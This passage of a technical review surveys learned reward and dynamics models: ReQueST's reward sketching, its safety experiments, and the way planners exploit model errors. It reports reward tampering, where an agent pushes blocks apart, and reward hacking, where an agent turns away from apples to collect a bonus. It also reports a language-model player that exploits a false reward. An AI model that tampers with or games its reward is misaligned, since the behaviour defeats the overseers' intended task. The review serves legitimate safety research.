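The dangerous-blocks version is about tampering, in which an agent interferes with the mechanism that delivers its reward. Two red blocks stand in the arena, and the distance between them determines the reward that an ordinary agent receives in training. A distance of about one metre signals a reward of 0, and the environment signals a reward of *r* by moving one block *r* metres further away. If the agent bumps into the block that the environment moves, the reward is wrong for only one step, because the environment puts the block back. If it pushes the other block, the distance stays wrong for the rest of the episode, so a single push can produce a high reward on every remaining step. Any contact with a block counts as a safety violation.

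Both versions come in three sizes. The apples are always the same distance from the start, but in a larger arena the edge or the blocks are further away, so the task is easier. The researchers trained a separate dynamics model for each of the six variants.

### Predicting 150 frames ahead

The dynamics model has 50 million weights and three parts. An encoder turns the frames seen so far into a hidden state, a recurrent network updates that state for each action, and a decoder draws the resulting frame. The training loss is the squared difference between predicted and real pixels. The model predicts a single future, whereas the Car Racing model predicted five possible next codes.

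Training such a model only to predict the next frame tends to produce poor long rollouts. Gregor, Jimenez Rezende and colleagues (2019) explain in *Shaping Belief States with Generative Environment Models for RL* that the last few frames almost determine the next one, so a network can predict it well without storing the layout of the room. To predict the view after a long walk and a turn, the network has to store what is behind the camera.

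Rahtz and colleagues therefore used a multi-step loss. They picked six moments in each recorded trajectory and rolled the model forward 150 steps from each, giving it the recorded actions but no further frames. They then compared the predicted and real images at ten randomly chosen steps of each rollout. This loss penalizes errors that build up over a rollout, and decoding only ten frames per rollout saves memory.

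Gregor and colleagues found that models predicting a single future gain less from this kind of training than models that can represent several possible futures. If an apple outside the camera's view is equally likely to be in either of two places, the prediction with the lowest squared error shows a half-transparent apple in each. This may be one reason for the ghostly apples that later caused problems.

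In the dangerous-blocks arena, the researchers also had the agent always start where the first frame was likely to show the blocks. Otherwise, the dynamics model drew blocks in arbitrary places.

Twenty contractors worked eight hours each and recorded 15,000 trajectories in total. Their instructions were to go everywhere, look at everything from many angles, eat apples only some of the time, and stay away from the edge or the blocks. The work was dull, and some contractors stood idle or walked in straight lines for whole trajectories. The researchers plotted how often each person's actions changed to check that such recordings were only a small part of the data. Training then took about two weeks on eight graphics processors.

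### Drawing a reward

A reward sketch is a curve that a person draws while watching a video to show how well the task is going at each moment. Moving the mouse cursor moves the video forwards or backwards, and the height of the curve at each frame is that frame's label. *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo et al., 2019) introduced the technique for a robot arm that lifts and stacks objects. One annotator could label hundreds of frames a minute.

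In the apple task, contractors drew on a scale from −10 to 10, which corresponds to training values from −1 to 1. These were the main rules:

| What the clip shows | Height of the sketch |
|---|---|
| No apple in view | 0 |
| An apple far away | 2.5 |
| An apple close by | 5 |
| An apple closer still | 7.5 |
| An apple very close | 10 |
| The agent too near the edge or a block, or falling | −10 |
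| A picture too blurred or distorted to read | 0 |

Heights between 0 and −10 were not allowed. A hazard also overrode everything else, so an apple beside the cliff still got −10.

Cabi and colleagues found that annotators agreed well on which moments of an episode were better but often disagreed on the overall scale, so they trained their reward model mainly on rankings. If the sketch put one frame more than 0.2 above another from the same episode, the predicted reward for that frame had to be at least 0.1 higher. Rahtz and colleagues instead trained their network to reproduce the sketched values. A single contractor did the sketching in each round, which avoids disagreement between people within a round, but the heights still varied from one sketch to the next.

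The researchers also corrected the labels. They trained a small reward model, checked the sketches it fitted worst, fixed any mistakes, and repeated this until they found no more. The 10 person-hours they report for sketching appear to cover only the contractors' time.

Cabi and colleagues say that sketching doesn't suit tasks where speed matters or tasks with cycles, such as walking, where it is hard to say that one moment is further along than another.

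### Random clips, then optimised ones

In the first round, the dynamics model generated 500 clips of 50 frames each from random actions. One contractor sketched them in eight hours, about a minute per clip, and the first reward model was trained on these sketches.

The second round used that reward model to synthesise 200 more clips, 100 to maximise predicted reward and 100 to minimise it. Each clip began from a state in a recorded trajectory that the dynamics model had not trained on. The optimiser used shooting and backpropagated gradients from the predicted reward through the pixels and the recurrent network to the actions. A contractor sketched the 200 clips in two hours, and the final reward model trained on both sets.

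Of the four acquisition functions in Reddy and colleagues' version, only the two based on predicted reward remained.

Most frames show neither a nearby apple nor a hazard. To keep these frames from dominating, the researchers filled 40% of every training batch with frames sketched as close to an apple, 30% with frames close to a hazard and 30% with the rest.

### Apples eaten and accidents caused

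For each variant, the researchers trained three reward models on the same sketches and tested each in five runs of 100 episodes. All 15 runs used the same dynamics model, so the reported spread doesn't include variation from training that model.

The table gives the cliff-edge results.

| Agent | Apples eaten, of 3 | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| ReQueST | About 2 | 3 to 20 times fewer falls in training than the model-free agent |
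| ReQueST with three-class labels | Barely 1 | Not the main problem |
| Model-free agent | 3 | Over 900 falls in training, at best |
| Random actions | About 1 | Fell in about half of the test episodes |

The model-free agent learns by trial and error, without a dynamics model. It received the true reward, 1 for each apple and −1 for each fall, so its lead in apples is not surprising. Larger penalties of −5 or −10 might have made it fall less often, but its training did not converge with them.

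All of the falls counted against ReQueST in training happened while contractors were recording data. If the model-free agent fell more than 900 times, and at most 20 times as often as the contractors, the contractors must have fallen at least 45 times in each arena. The researchers say they did not try very hard to prevent these falls and that incentives for care could bring the number close to zero. The agent itself fell very few times once deployed.

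The model-free agent is a weak baseline for safety, however, because it can learn about the cliff only by falling off it. Rahtz and colleagues say that a comparison with an agent trained under a learned safety constraint would be invaluable, but they did not run one.

In the dangerous-blocks arena, the model-free agent barely did the task. It pushed the blocks as far apart as it could, and its reward then stayed high until the end of the episode whether or not it ate an apple. ReQueST's agent was the only one that could collect apples there. It touched blocks more often than the cliff-edge agent fell, because the blocks are on the way to the apples and are hard to avoid in the smaller arenas.

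This result is weaker evidence than it may seem that the agent can resist a temptation to push the blocks apart. ReQueST's agent gets its predicted reward from camera frames, so it gains nothing by separating a block from its partner and only has to treat the blocks as obstacles. Keeping the reward out of the agent's reach is an advantage of the design, but any agent with a reward model trained on human sketches would have the same advantage, even without synthesised queries.

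The three-class version used labels like those of the original ReQueST: good when the agent ate an apple, unsafe near a hazard and neutral otherwise. Its reward model received five frames at a time so that it could detect an apple vanishing. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed the agent eating an apple, so the network had few examples of the good label. With sketches, every clip in which an apple came into view was informative.

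### Training without any accidents

The contractors' recordings included some falls and some contact with the blocks, so the dynamics model had been trained on the unsafe states it was supposed to help the agent avoid. The researchers therefore removed every recording that contained an unsafe state, retrained the dynamics model, had contractors sketch clips from the new model and trained new reward models. The agent's safety in the tests did not change significantly, either at the cliff edge or among the blocks.

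This is probably the most important result for practical use, where the aim is no accidents at all. It is a little surprising, because the new dynamics model was trained without footage of a fall. The sketching rules probably explain it. Contractors drew −10 as soon as the agent came close to the edge, and careful recordings show plenty of edges from a short distance away. The dynamics model could be quite wrong about what lies beyond the edge as long as it generated the last safe frames correctly.

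Rahtz and colleagues acknowledge that ReQueST relies to some extent on such near-unsafe states, and that some tasks have none. For example, if a robot holds a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, the cup is safe until the gripper opens, and a moment later it can't be saved. They suggest recording people dropping plastic cups and hoping that the dynamics model generalises to porcelain. An agent that stays close to well-rewarded behaviour may also never open its gripper, but this can't be relied on when the hazard lies directly on the way to the goal, as the blocks do.

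Without near-unsafe states, the dynamics model's predictions about the accident itself start to matter, and later work suggests that they can be too optimistic. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) studies safety filters, which override a robot's action when a world model predicts that it leads to failure. Outside its training data, the world model predicted outcomes that were too benign, so the filter missed unfamiliar hazards and even some familiar ones. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes the same problem and proposes a filter that measures the world model's recent prediction error, uses it to derive a range of possible states, and evaluates an action by the worst state in that range. This reduced failures in simulation and on hardware, even though the world model was wrong.

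### Shimmering apples and dissolving rooms

The deployed agent still left one apple in three uneaten, and the researchers developed two ways to find out why. They could load a state from a failed episode into the dynamics model and steer from there with a keyboard while watching a graph of predicted reward. They could also look at the imagined rollouts that the planner had rejected. In one episode, the agent turned away from an apple in plain view. One rejected rollout went to the apple, so the planner had found a path, but the reward model had not responded to the apple.

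The reward model rarely failed this completely. More often, the problem began with the generated images. Apples appeared and disappeared as the agent moved, causing the predicted reward to fluctuate, and long rollouts sometimes degraded into a jumble of colours. In other cases, the predicted reward didn't rise steadily as the agent approached an apple, or reached a slightly wrong value.

Rahtz and colleagues suspect that most of the reward model's mistakes come from the poor quality of the imagined frames, though they say that drawing exact heights consistently is also hard. More training data would improve the frames only to a point. In a separate experiment, they trained dynamics models on up to 100,000 trajectories of random actions. The test loss fell smoothly as the dataset grew, roughly following a power law, but even the largest model still produced some scenes that shimmered or dissolved.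 They think the network architecture was probably the bottleneck.

### A bonus for looking away

A small error in the predicted reward could matter a great deal because the agent got the hand-written bonus of 100 for eating an apple only if the predicted reward reached 0.7 and then dropped sharply. If the predicted reward peaked at 0.65, the agent could eat an apple and get no bonus.

The opposite error was worse. An apple also disappears from view when the agent turns sharply away from it. The agent sometimes hacked the reward by walking up to an apple, turning away to collect the bonus, then looking back and doing it again.

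The planner favored the trick because the bonus was so large. With the planner's discount of 0.99 per step, facing an apple at very close range for a whole 100-step plan is worth at most about 63. A single bonus in the first 45 steps is worth more. The planner's candidate sequences probably also made the trick more likely, because nearly all of them begin with a turn.

Synthesised queries could not have exposed this error, because the query optimiser used only the learned reward. Labels would not have helped either, because the fault was in the rule that awarded the bonus based on the reward model's predictions. A contractor who followed the labelling rules for a clip of the trick would sketch a high value beside the apple and 0 once the apple was out of view. Both values are correct, but together they trigger the bonus.

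The researchers conclude that anyone using this method should consider early on whether a network given one frame at a time can detect the event that matters, since eating an apple, for example, is a change between frames. They also found dense reward curves awkward for a task with several stages, because either the curve has to restart after every apple or the labeller has to keep track of everything that has happened so far.

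Errors in the learned reward are easier to repair. In the robot experiments of Cabi and colleagues, early policies often exploited "delusions", undesired behaviours with a high predicted reward. Someone then sketched rewards for these episodes, and the reward model was trained on the new labels. Two or three cycles were usually enough. They found the delusions by running the policy on a real robot, which is acceptable with a small arm confined to a 35-centimetre basket.

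### Zero for video that nobody can read

Contractors had to sketch something for every frame, even when the scene had become unrecognizable. They were told to draw 0 when a clip was too blurred to follow. If an apple was partly missing or transparent and they were unsure about it, they were to treat it as absent.

Labellers also give a height of zero to an ordinary view of a wall. Frames in which a person saw nothing of interest therefore have the same label in the training data as frames in which a person could not see what was happening, and the reward model learns to predict about 0 for both. Both also fall into the group that makes up 30% of every batch. The researchers don't report how many frames were unreadable.

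The rule helps when the optimiser finds a smear of colour with a high predicted reward. The label of 0 removes that false positive, so the predicted reward no longer steers the planner towards smears. Leaving the frame out of the training data would have left the error in place.

Unreadable frames are a problem when they hide something bad. A real fall ends the episode, so the recordings contain almost nothing of what follows one, and the dynamics model may well generate meaningless images there. Suppose an imagined plan of 100 frames passes an apple for 10 frames at 0.6 each, spends 5 frames at the cliff edge at −1 each, and is a blur for the remaining 85. If the blurred frames get 0, the undiscounted total is 6 − 5 = 1, which is higher than the total for standing still with no apple in view. If the picture had stayed clear and a contractor had marked those 85 frames as a fall, at −1 each,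 the total would have been −84.

A sketch of −10 for blur would avoid this and make the agent cautious wherever the dynamics model is poor. But it would also punish the agent for approaching any apple that shimmers, as many did in this experiment. Labelling blur as zero seems a defensible compromise, though a separate "can't tell" label would have kept information that a zero loses.

When an apple vanished and then reappeared as the agent backed away, the instructions told contractors to treat it as a new apple. They had no way to report that the video showed something impossible. Bhamidipaty and colleagues instead ask labellers which of two imagined trajectories is more plausible, and use the answers to train the dynamics model rather than the reward model. Most adults can spot some errors, such as an agent passing through a wall, without knowing anything about the task.

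### Choosing a reward model by watching the agent

The usual way to check whether a reward model is good enough to deploy is to measure its prediction error on held-out labelled data. Rahtz and colleagues found that this error corresponded relatively poorly to how well the agent then performed.

The first reason they give is that the held-back clips came from random actions and optimised queries, so they did not represent the states a deployed agent visits. The second is that, because of the bonus, the agent's behaviour depended on whether a prediction was just above or just below a threshold, which hardly affects the average error. They tried to make a better test set by driving straight at apples in the dynamics model and sketching the clips carefully themselves, but gave up because it took too long to repeat for six variants.

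The most informative check was driving around in the dynamics model by hand and watching the predicted reward, but this was too slow for comparing many reward models. The researchers instead chose the reward model's training settings by running agents in the actual arena and seeing which did best, which they concede would not be possible in the real world. The count of training accidents apparently leaves out any falls during that tuning. It probably also leaves out falls during the model-free agent's tuning, so the comparison between the two agents may still be fair. But the claim of near-zero accidents holds only for someone who already knows good settings.

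### What the optimised clips contributed

The experiment shows that the whole procedure can work with human data, but not how much the gradient-based queries added, because the researchers didn't train a final reward model without them for comparison.

The nearest evidence comes from a test in which they trained reward models on different fractions of all the sketches. The number of apples eaten stopped rising at about 250 sketches. But they drew each fraction from a pool of random and optimised clips, so 250 sketches would include about 70 optimised ones if they sampled evenly. The plateau doesn't show whether those 70 helped or whether 250 random clips would have been just as good. The test also measured apples eaten, but reward-maximising queries are mainly meant to remove false positives, which may affect safety more than the number of apples eaten.

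The planner limits what the test results can show as well. The agent chose among 128 random action sequences at a time, all of the form "turn, then walk". A search as weak as this will often miss a false positive that a gradient-based optimiser would find within seconds. So the low number of accidents is evidence that the reward model was good enough for this planner, and it would be a mistake to assume that it would hold up against a stronger one. (Whether the query search looks for errors in the same places as the planner is a further question, for a later section.)

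### Can people see the danger?

ReQueST assumes that a person can recognise an unsafe state, or at least a wider set of states that includes it. People can easily recognise a cliff edge or a red block, and Rahtz and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable for tasks of current practical interest. But they worry that future systems might tamper in ways that are harmful because people can't recognise them in a video. They expect labellers would then need help from other methods of supervising capable AI systems.

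The method also needs many people who can explore safely. Twenty contractors could share the work in the arena because anyone can steer around it after reading a page of instructions, but few people can fly a helicopter. General exploration would also not be enough for aerobatics, since a helicopter behaves differently in a loop than in level flight, and somebody would have to fly the loops to record them. The researchers are unsure how their figures would carry over even to loading a dishwasher.

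### Robots and learned simulators since 2022

Rahtz and colleagues ended by asking what would happen on a real robot. Nobody appears to have published an answer using ReQueST itself. Netanyahu and colleagues later reimplemented the method, but only in a two-dimensional simulation.

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) presents the closest work on hardware, a safety filter for a robot arm that lifts an open bag of sweets without spilling them. Spills are hard to define with a formula, so people labelled the visible failures in recorded trajectories. The filter then learned inside a world model which actions lead to a spill. On the real arm, it took over when a human operator tried to pull the bag up sharply by the wrong end, and slowed the operator down when the bag swung from side to side. Like ReQueST, it combines human labels with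 consequences imagined by a learned model. But people label recordings, so someone has to record spills first, which is acceptable here because spilled sweets are harmless.

Progress has been faster on another of the 2022 hopes, which was to test a ReQueST agent by running it entirely inside the learned simulator. This was possible in principle, but the dynamics models in the apple experiment could not stay coherent for a whole episode. Video world models are now much better. *RoboWorld* (Jeon and Ye, 2026) ran robot policies inside one, had a vision-language model score the resulting videos, and found a correlation of 0.989 between the scores and results on real robots.

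A high correlation means that the simulator ranks policies well, but the correlation can be high even if the simulator overstates every policy's success rate by 20 percentage points. A survey, *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), finds such evaluations useful for comparing policies, although the predicted and real success rates do not always match. Another survey, *No Free Checker* (2026), notes that a generated video may show a task succeeding where the robot would have failed. Deciding whether to deploy a robot near people requires knowing how often it fails, which cannot be learned from a ranking.

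Sampling can also easily miss rare failures, which was the original reason for synthesising queries. *StressDream* (2026) searches for such failures in video world models of driving and robot manipulation. While ReQueST looks for actions that lead to an informative outcome, StressDream keeps the actions fixed and looks for a bad but plausible way for the world to respond, such as a collision described in words. On 100 driving cases in eight categories of dangerous event, it produced the described event more reliably than generating many random videos and keeping the best one. It needs a plausibility term, similar to ReQueST's realism penalty, to keep the videos from degrading during the search. For driving, plausibility was checked with a video-quality score, but a sharp, steady video can still show a car moving in a physically impossible way.

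## Planning experiments in which optimisers exploit learned dynamics

Running an imagined trajectory's actions in the true environment shows whether the trajectory could happen, which nobody can tell for certain from a video. Researchers who study planning do this routinely in simulators, where accidents do no harm. They usually give the planner an exact reward function or a goal to reach instead of a reward model, so if a plan does much worse in the environment than in the dynamics model, the dynamics model must be wrong. The shortfall measures model exploitation directly, without any labelling.

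### A reactor plan that broke its pressure limit

An early demonstration comes from Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*. They simulated a chemical reactor with three valves, which set the flows in two feeds and an output stream. The task was to raise production from 100 to 130 kilomoles an hour while keeping the pressure below 3,000 kilopascals, the point at which the plant shuts down. (The main text gives the limit as 300, which must be a slip, because the target pressure was 2,850.)

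The dynamics model was a small recurrent network trained on about half a million steps of operation under conventional controllers. The optimiser planned 30 hours ahead, in 300 steps. It started from the valve settings the conventional controllers would have chosen and made 10,000 gradient updates. The resulting plan moved the valves abruptly. When the researchers ran it in the simulator, the plant departed far from the predicted trajectory and exceeded the pressure limit.

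The conventional controllers probably never moved the valves as the plan did, so the recordings would not have covered such movements. The optimiser also had 900 numbers to adjust, which gave it many ways to find an error. A shortage of data is an unlikely explanation, since half a million steps is a lot for ten measurements and three valves.

Boney and colleagues then turned to Half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with six joints that earns reward for forward speed. They trained three dynamics models for 300 episodes each and tested several planners on them, running five episodes per model. Each dynamics model was an ensemble, but planning used only the average of its predictions, with no penalty where they disagreed.

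| Planner | Return in the simulator |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy method | 10,955 ± 2,865 |
| Cross-entropy method with a denoising penalty | 12,967 ± 3,216 |
| Gradients | Failed |
| Gradients with a denoising penalty | 12,796 ± 2,716 |

Without the penalty, gradient planning chose actions that drove the simulator into unstable states, so there was no return to report. With the penalty, it had the second-best result. The penalty's benefit to the cross-entropy method is less certain. If the ± figures are standard deviations over 15 episodes, the improvement of about 2,000 is less than two standard errors, and episodes that share a dynamics model are not independent.

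They also compared predicted and real rewards for single plans, using dynamics models trained on only five episodes. In Cartpole, where the only control is a force on a cart, the two agreed and the penalty made no difference. On Half-cheetah, the gradient planner found plans with high predicted rewards that did not earn high rewards in the simulator, and the cross-entropy method did the same to a lesser degree.

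Boney and colleagues compare this kind of planning to an adversarial attack on the agent's own dynamics model, and suggest that a more efficient optimiser is more likely to exploit the model's errors. If so, the efficiency that makes gradients attractive for query synthesis also makes this exploitation more likely. They also argue that replanning made the exploitation worse, because each new plan continued from the last one and the optimiser therefore spent more updates on every action.

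### Why denoising error points towards familiar behaviour

Their penalty lowers a plan's score where it departs from past experience. Let x be a short window of the trajectory, containing both states and actions, and let p(x) be the density of such windows in the recordings. The planner maximises

predicted return + α · Σ log p(x)

where α sets the strength of the penalty and the sum runs over all the windows in the plan. Unlike ReQueST's realism penalty, this one covers the actions too, so it counts against abrupt valve movements even if the dynamics model predicts a harmless outcome.

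A gradient planner needs only the gradient of log p(x), which a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to remove noise, can supply. Training adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to a recorded window x to get y, then adjusts the network g to minimise the squared error between g(y) and x. The guess with the lowest expected squared error is the average of all the windows that could have produced y, weighted by their probabilities given y, so a perfect denoiser gives g(y) = E[x | y].

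The density of the noisy windows is

p(y) = ∫ p(x) N(y; x, σ²) dx

where N is the Gaussian density. Differentiating N with respect to y multiplies it by (x − y)/σ², so

∇p(y) = ∫ p(x) N(y; x, σ²) · (x − y)/σ² dx

Now divide both sides by p(y). The left side becomes ∇ log p(y). The right side becomes the average of (x − y)/σ² over the windows that could have produced y. Therefore

∇ log p(y) = (E[x | y] − y)/σ² = (g(y) − y)/σ²

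The denoiser's correction is therefore proportional to the gradient of the log-density and points towards more familiar behaviour. For example, suppose x is a single number with a standard normal distribution and σ = 0.5. The noisy values have a variance of 1.25, and the best denoiser is g(y) = 0.8y. At y = 2, its correction is −0.4. The gradient of the log-density there is −2/1.25 = −1.6, and multiplying it by σ² = 0.25 also gives −0.4.

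The formula describes noisy windows, but a plan has no noise. Boney and colleagues treat the noisy and noise-free densities as nearly equal, and note that the noisy one may behave better in practice because it is smoother. To use the result, a programmer subtracts α‖g(x) − x‖² from the predicted return and treats g(x) as a constant when differentiating. The penalty then pushes x towards g(x).

With the penalised plan, the reactor reached the new production rate in about ten hours, much faster than with the conventional controllers, and its real trajectory stayed close to the predicted one.

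### Exploiting the penalty

The denoiser is also a learned network, so an optimiser might find its errors too. Boney and colleagues raise this problem, but claim that planners will not exploit the denoiser's inaccuracies because, unlike most density models, it explicitly models the gradient of the log-density.

This argument has some merit for a planner that only moves along g(x) − x. Such a planner isn't maximising any output of the denoiser, so it isn't pushed towards strange inputs, although wrong corrections can still misdirect it. But they didn't use that planner, because they found no benefit in treating g(x) as a constant. They subtracted the plain squared error and differentiated through the denoiser as well. The cross-entropy method uses only the correction's squared size, not its direction. Both planners therefore minimised a number computed by a network, which encourages exploitation.

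An optimiser can exploit even a perfect denoiser, because an unfamiliar plan may receive only a small correction. Suppose a walker's recorded steps fall into two equal clusters, left-foot steps around −2 and right-foot steps around 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 once noise is included. A plan at 0 is halfway between them, like a step with both feet at once. By symmetry the denoiser leaves this plan unchanged, so its penalty is zero, as it is at the centre of either cluster, even though the density at 0 is about 1,500 times lower than at those centres.

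The two versions of the penalty also push in opposite directions here. Just to the right of 0, the correction g(x) − x points towards the right-foot cluster and away from the bad plan at 0. But the plain squared error is lowest at 0, so a planner that minimises it moves towards the bad plan.

A follow-up paper gave up part of the original approach. Boney, Kannala and Ilin (2019), in *Regularizing Model-Based Planning with Energy-Based Models*, acknowledge that denoising error is not an accurate penalty for gradient-free planning. They also cite earlier findings that networks trained to output the gradient directly are not robust in practice. Their replacement is a network E whose output is an energy, meaning −log p up to a constant. It trains on the same noisy data by minimising

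‖x − y + σ² ∇E(y)‖²

so that its gradient matches the formula derived above. In the two-cluster example, a correct energy is about 7.3 higher at 0 than at the clusters, and the planner would avoid the gap between them.

With dynamics models trained on 300 episodes of Half-cheetah, the cross-entropy method achieved a return of 13,052 with the energy penalty, a negligible 85 more than with the denoising penalty. With models trained on only five episodes, the energy penalty kept predicted rewards visibly closer to real rewards than the denoising penalty did.

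The follow-up does not show that planners can't exploit the energy network, which also reduces a plan to one number. The original claim remains unproven, and the reason given for it does not apply to the planners in the experiments. The best evidence for the claim comes from the reactor, where 10,000 updates against the penalty produced a plan that worked. On Half-cheetah, the gradient planner made only 10 updates per plan, which is a much weaker test.

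Both penalties also discourage useful new behaviour. Agents that learned from scratch with the denoising penalty improved rapidly at first, but on Half-cheetah they stopped improving after about ten episodes, well below the performance the ensemble method eventually reached. Boney, Di Palo and colleagues attribute at least part of this to a lack of exploration.

### The model-simulator gap

Agrawal and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in December 2025, measure exploitation in dynamics models that predict compressed descriptions of camera images. The current version uses the term "model-simulator gap" for the mismatch between the outcome the model predicts for a plan and the outcome when the simulator runs the same actions. The planner's objective is to end close to a goal image, so a plan that exploits the model reaches the goal in the model's prediction but ends somewhere else in the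 simulator.

In PointMaze, the planner applies forces to roll a ball through a maze. The gap grew as gradient planning proceeded but stayed near zero under the cross-entropy method. Both planners used the same dynamics model, so the amount of exploitation depended on the optimiser as well as the model. The likely reason is that the cross-entropy method averages many good action sequences. Sampling will rarely find an error that appears only for one very precise sequence, and averaging will remove it, whereas a gradient can lead straight to it.

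A dynamics model that is safe with one planner may therefore be unsafe with another, so researchers have to test it with the optimiser that will use it.

### Corrected plans and perturbed recordings

Agrawal and colleagues considered two explanations for the poor performance of gradient planning and devised a fix for each. The optimiser might be taking the dynamics model into states that its training data did not cover, where small errors accumulate from step to step. Or the planning objective might be so bumpy that gradient descent gets stuck in poor local optima.

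*Online World Modeling* addresses coverage by retraining on corrected plans:

1. Take the first and last states of a recorded trajectory and plan from one to the other by gradient descent.
2. Run the planned actions in the simulator, and record the states that really follow.
3. Add this corrected trajectory to the training data.
4. Retrain the dynamics model on it, and repeat.

*Adversarial World Modeling*, the training on shifted recordings described earlier, addresses the bumps. For recorded transitions from z to z′ under action a, it trains the dynamics model f to predict the recorded outcome despite the worst small shifts δ:

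minimise over f the average of max over δ ‖f(z + δ_z, a + δ_a) − z′‖²

Finding the worst shift exactly would be slow, so the method starts from a random shift and computes one gradient. It then moves every number in the shift a fixed distance in the direction that increases the error, and clips the result to a permitted range, set as a fraction of the normal variation in the data. Taking two or three steps made training slower and did not consistently help.

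The target remains z′ even though a different action would lead to a slightly different state, so adversarial training teaches the dynamics model to ignore small changes to its inputs, including some that matter. This smooths the planning objective but works only for small shifts, and performance fell considerably when the researchers allowed large shifts to the states.

The table shows the results over 50 trials per task, with replanning after each action. The first four rows give the percentage of successful trials. For the rope and the pile of particles, the figures are similarity scores from 0 to 100.

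| Task | Gradients, original model | Gradients, corrected plans | Gradients, adversarial training | Cross-entropy, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| Roll a ball through a maze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
| Pass through a door between rooms | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |
| Reach with a two-joint arm | 42 | – | 76 | 66 |
| Arrange a rope | 17.7 | – | 39.5 | 39.5 |
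| Arrange a pile of particles | 74.1 | – | 78.7 | 80.3 |

Adversarial training improved gradient planning on every task and narrowed the gap between the model and the simulator. With this training, gradient planning matched or beat the cross-entropy method on every task except the particles. Small leads mean little, since the difference between 98% and 92% in the maze is only three trials. Adversarial training also helped a dynamics model with a different design, raising its success rate from 72% to 82% with the block and from 74% to 80% with the door.

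Retraining on corrected plans helped only in the maze. Agrawal and colleagues report that it did not reduce the model-simulator gap and left the planning objective as bumpy as before. They infer that poor coverage is not necessarily the cause of the gap and that more data and computing power alone won't make gradient planning viable.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. They tried one procedure, using 500 to 6,000 corrected trajectories per task, and it raised the success rate in the maze by 20 percentage points. An earlier version of the paper reported the same three success rates for this repair and presented both repairs as improvements. The experiment does show that correcting some of the optimiser's mistakes does not necessarily make the next plan trustworthy. One possible reason is that each round of retraining changes the dynamics model, and the optimiser then finds the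 new model's errors.

Replanning also hides much of the damage from exploitation, because the planner sees the real state after every action and can recover. The earlier version includes results for plans that ran to the end without correction. With the original model, gradient planning then succeeded in 54% of trials with the block, 24% in the maze and 10% with the door. Adversarial training raised these figures to 82%, 70% and 34%. Exploitation doesn't explain every failure, since some plans probably missed the goal even in the dynamics model. But these figures are more relevant to ReQueST than the ones in the table, because a synthesised query is also a plan without correction.

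### How dynamics and reward errors combine

These planners had an objective that was correct by definition. With a learned reward model there are two sources of error, and Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, prove a bound on their combined effect. Let J be the true discounted return of a policy in the true environment, and let Ĵ be the return that the two learned models predict for it. Then

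|J − Ĵ| ≤ ε_rew / (1 − γ) + γ L_r (1 + L_π) ε_dyn / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ L_f (1 + L_π))]

Here γ is the discount per step, and ε_rew and ε_dyn are the largest errors that the reward model and the dynamics model make on any state and action. The constants L_f, L_r and L_π limit how sensitive the true dynamics, the true reward and the policy are to their inputs. For example, if L_f = 2, two inputs that differ by 1 lead to next states that differ by at most 2.

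The proof follows the gap between the real state s and the imagined state ŝ. Each step multiplies the existing gap by at most L_f(1 + L_π) and adds a new error of at most ε_dyn. The difference between the true reward and the predicted reward at each step then splits into two parts (leaving out the actions):

R(s) − R̂(ŝ) = [R(s) − R(ŝ)] + [R(ŝ) − R̂(ŝ)]

The first bracket comes from being in a different state than the dynamics model predicted, and the second is the reward model's error at the imagined state. Summing their largest possible values over time gives the bound.

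For a fixed sequence of actions, L_π is 0. If γ = 0.9, L_f = L_r = 1 and both models have errors of 0.01, the reward model contributes at most 0.1 to the error in the return, and the dynamics model at most 0.9. With γ = 0.99, these bounds become 1 and 99. The dynamics model's bound is larger because an error in the dynamics shifts every later state, while an error in the reward model affects only the step where it occurs.

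The assumptions are demanding. The dynamics must be deterministic, and γL_f(1 + L_π) must be less than 1, so that errors grow more slowly than the discount shrinks them. With γ = 0.99 and a fixed action sequence, the second condition fails once L_f exceeds about 1.01. At a cliff edge, two positions a centimetre apart can lead to very different next states. L_f is then very large, so the bound does not apply where an error would be most dangerous.

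Timor and colleagues checked the inequality on 525 small synthetic problems. It held in every one, but the median bound was about 65 times the actual error. In a few cases the bound was almost exact.

The bound is relevant to exploitation because it uses worst-case errors. An optimiser searches for the inputs where the model's errors most inflate a plan's score, so an average error on recorded data can't guarantee anything about an optimised plan. But nobody can measure the largest error of an image model over all states and actions, so the bound is more useful for explaining the risk than for estimating its size.

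They also measured how average errors fall as training data grows, in a small artificial environment. Ten times as many samples reduced the reward model's squared error by about 89% and the dynamics model's by only 22%. Some difference is expected because a state consists of many numbers rather than one, although its size depends on the networks and the task. The result also fits Rahtz and colleagues' suspicion that poor imagined frames caused most of their reward model's mistakes.

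### Ten points for a dance that never happened

Some dynamics models predict the reward as part of the next observation. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (Gou, Tu and colleagues, July 2026) gives an example from the text adventure *Detective*. The same language model chose the player's actions and, with a different prompt, predicted how the game would respond.

In a closet, the player decided to try something silly and danced. The predicted response was that dancing was not possible there, and then that the score had gone up by ten points. The player concluded that amusing actions earn points and sang next.

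The agent here turned a random prediction error into a strategy without a gradient-based optimiser; trying things and repeating what works is enough. A person checking the transcript would notice the error at once, because the refusal and the reward appeared side by side, but would not so readily notice that a reactor's predicted pressure was wrong by a few hundred kilopascals.

Gou and colleagues present this as an illustration and did not estimate how often such errors occur. They also trained a new version of the language model on targets from imagined play, and measured how much of the benefit of having past games in view it retained without them. On *Detective* it retained 19% when the imagined games ran for up to 100 decisions, 68% when they had two decisions with one predicted response between them, and 87% when they had one decision and no predicted response. Over five games, the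 averages were 57% with one predicted response and 84% with none, although in one game the predicted response helped.

### What changes when nobody executes the plan

A planner's mistakes have consequences because something carries out its plans, whereas a query only has to be shown to someone. If the reactor's optimiser had been synthesising queries, it would not have broken any pressure limit, and the worst immediate result would have been a wasted label.

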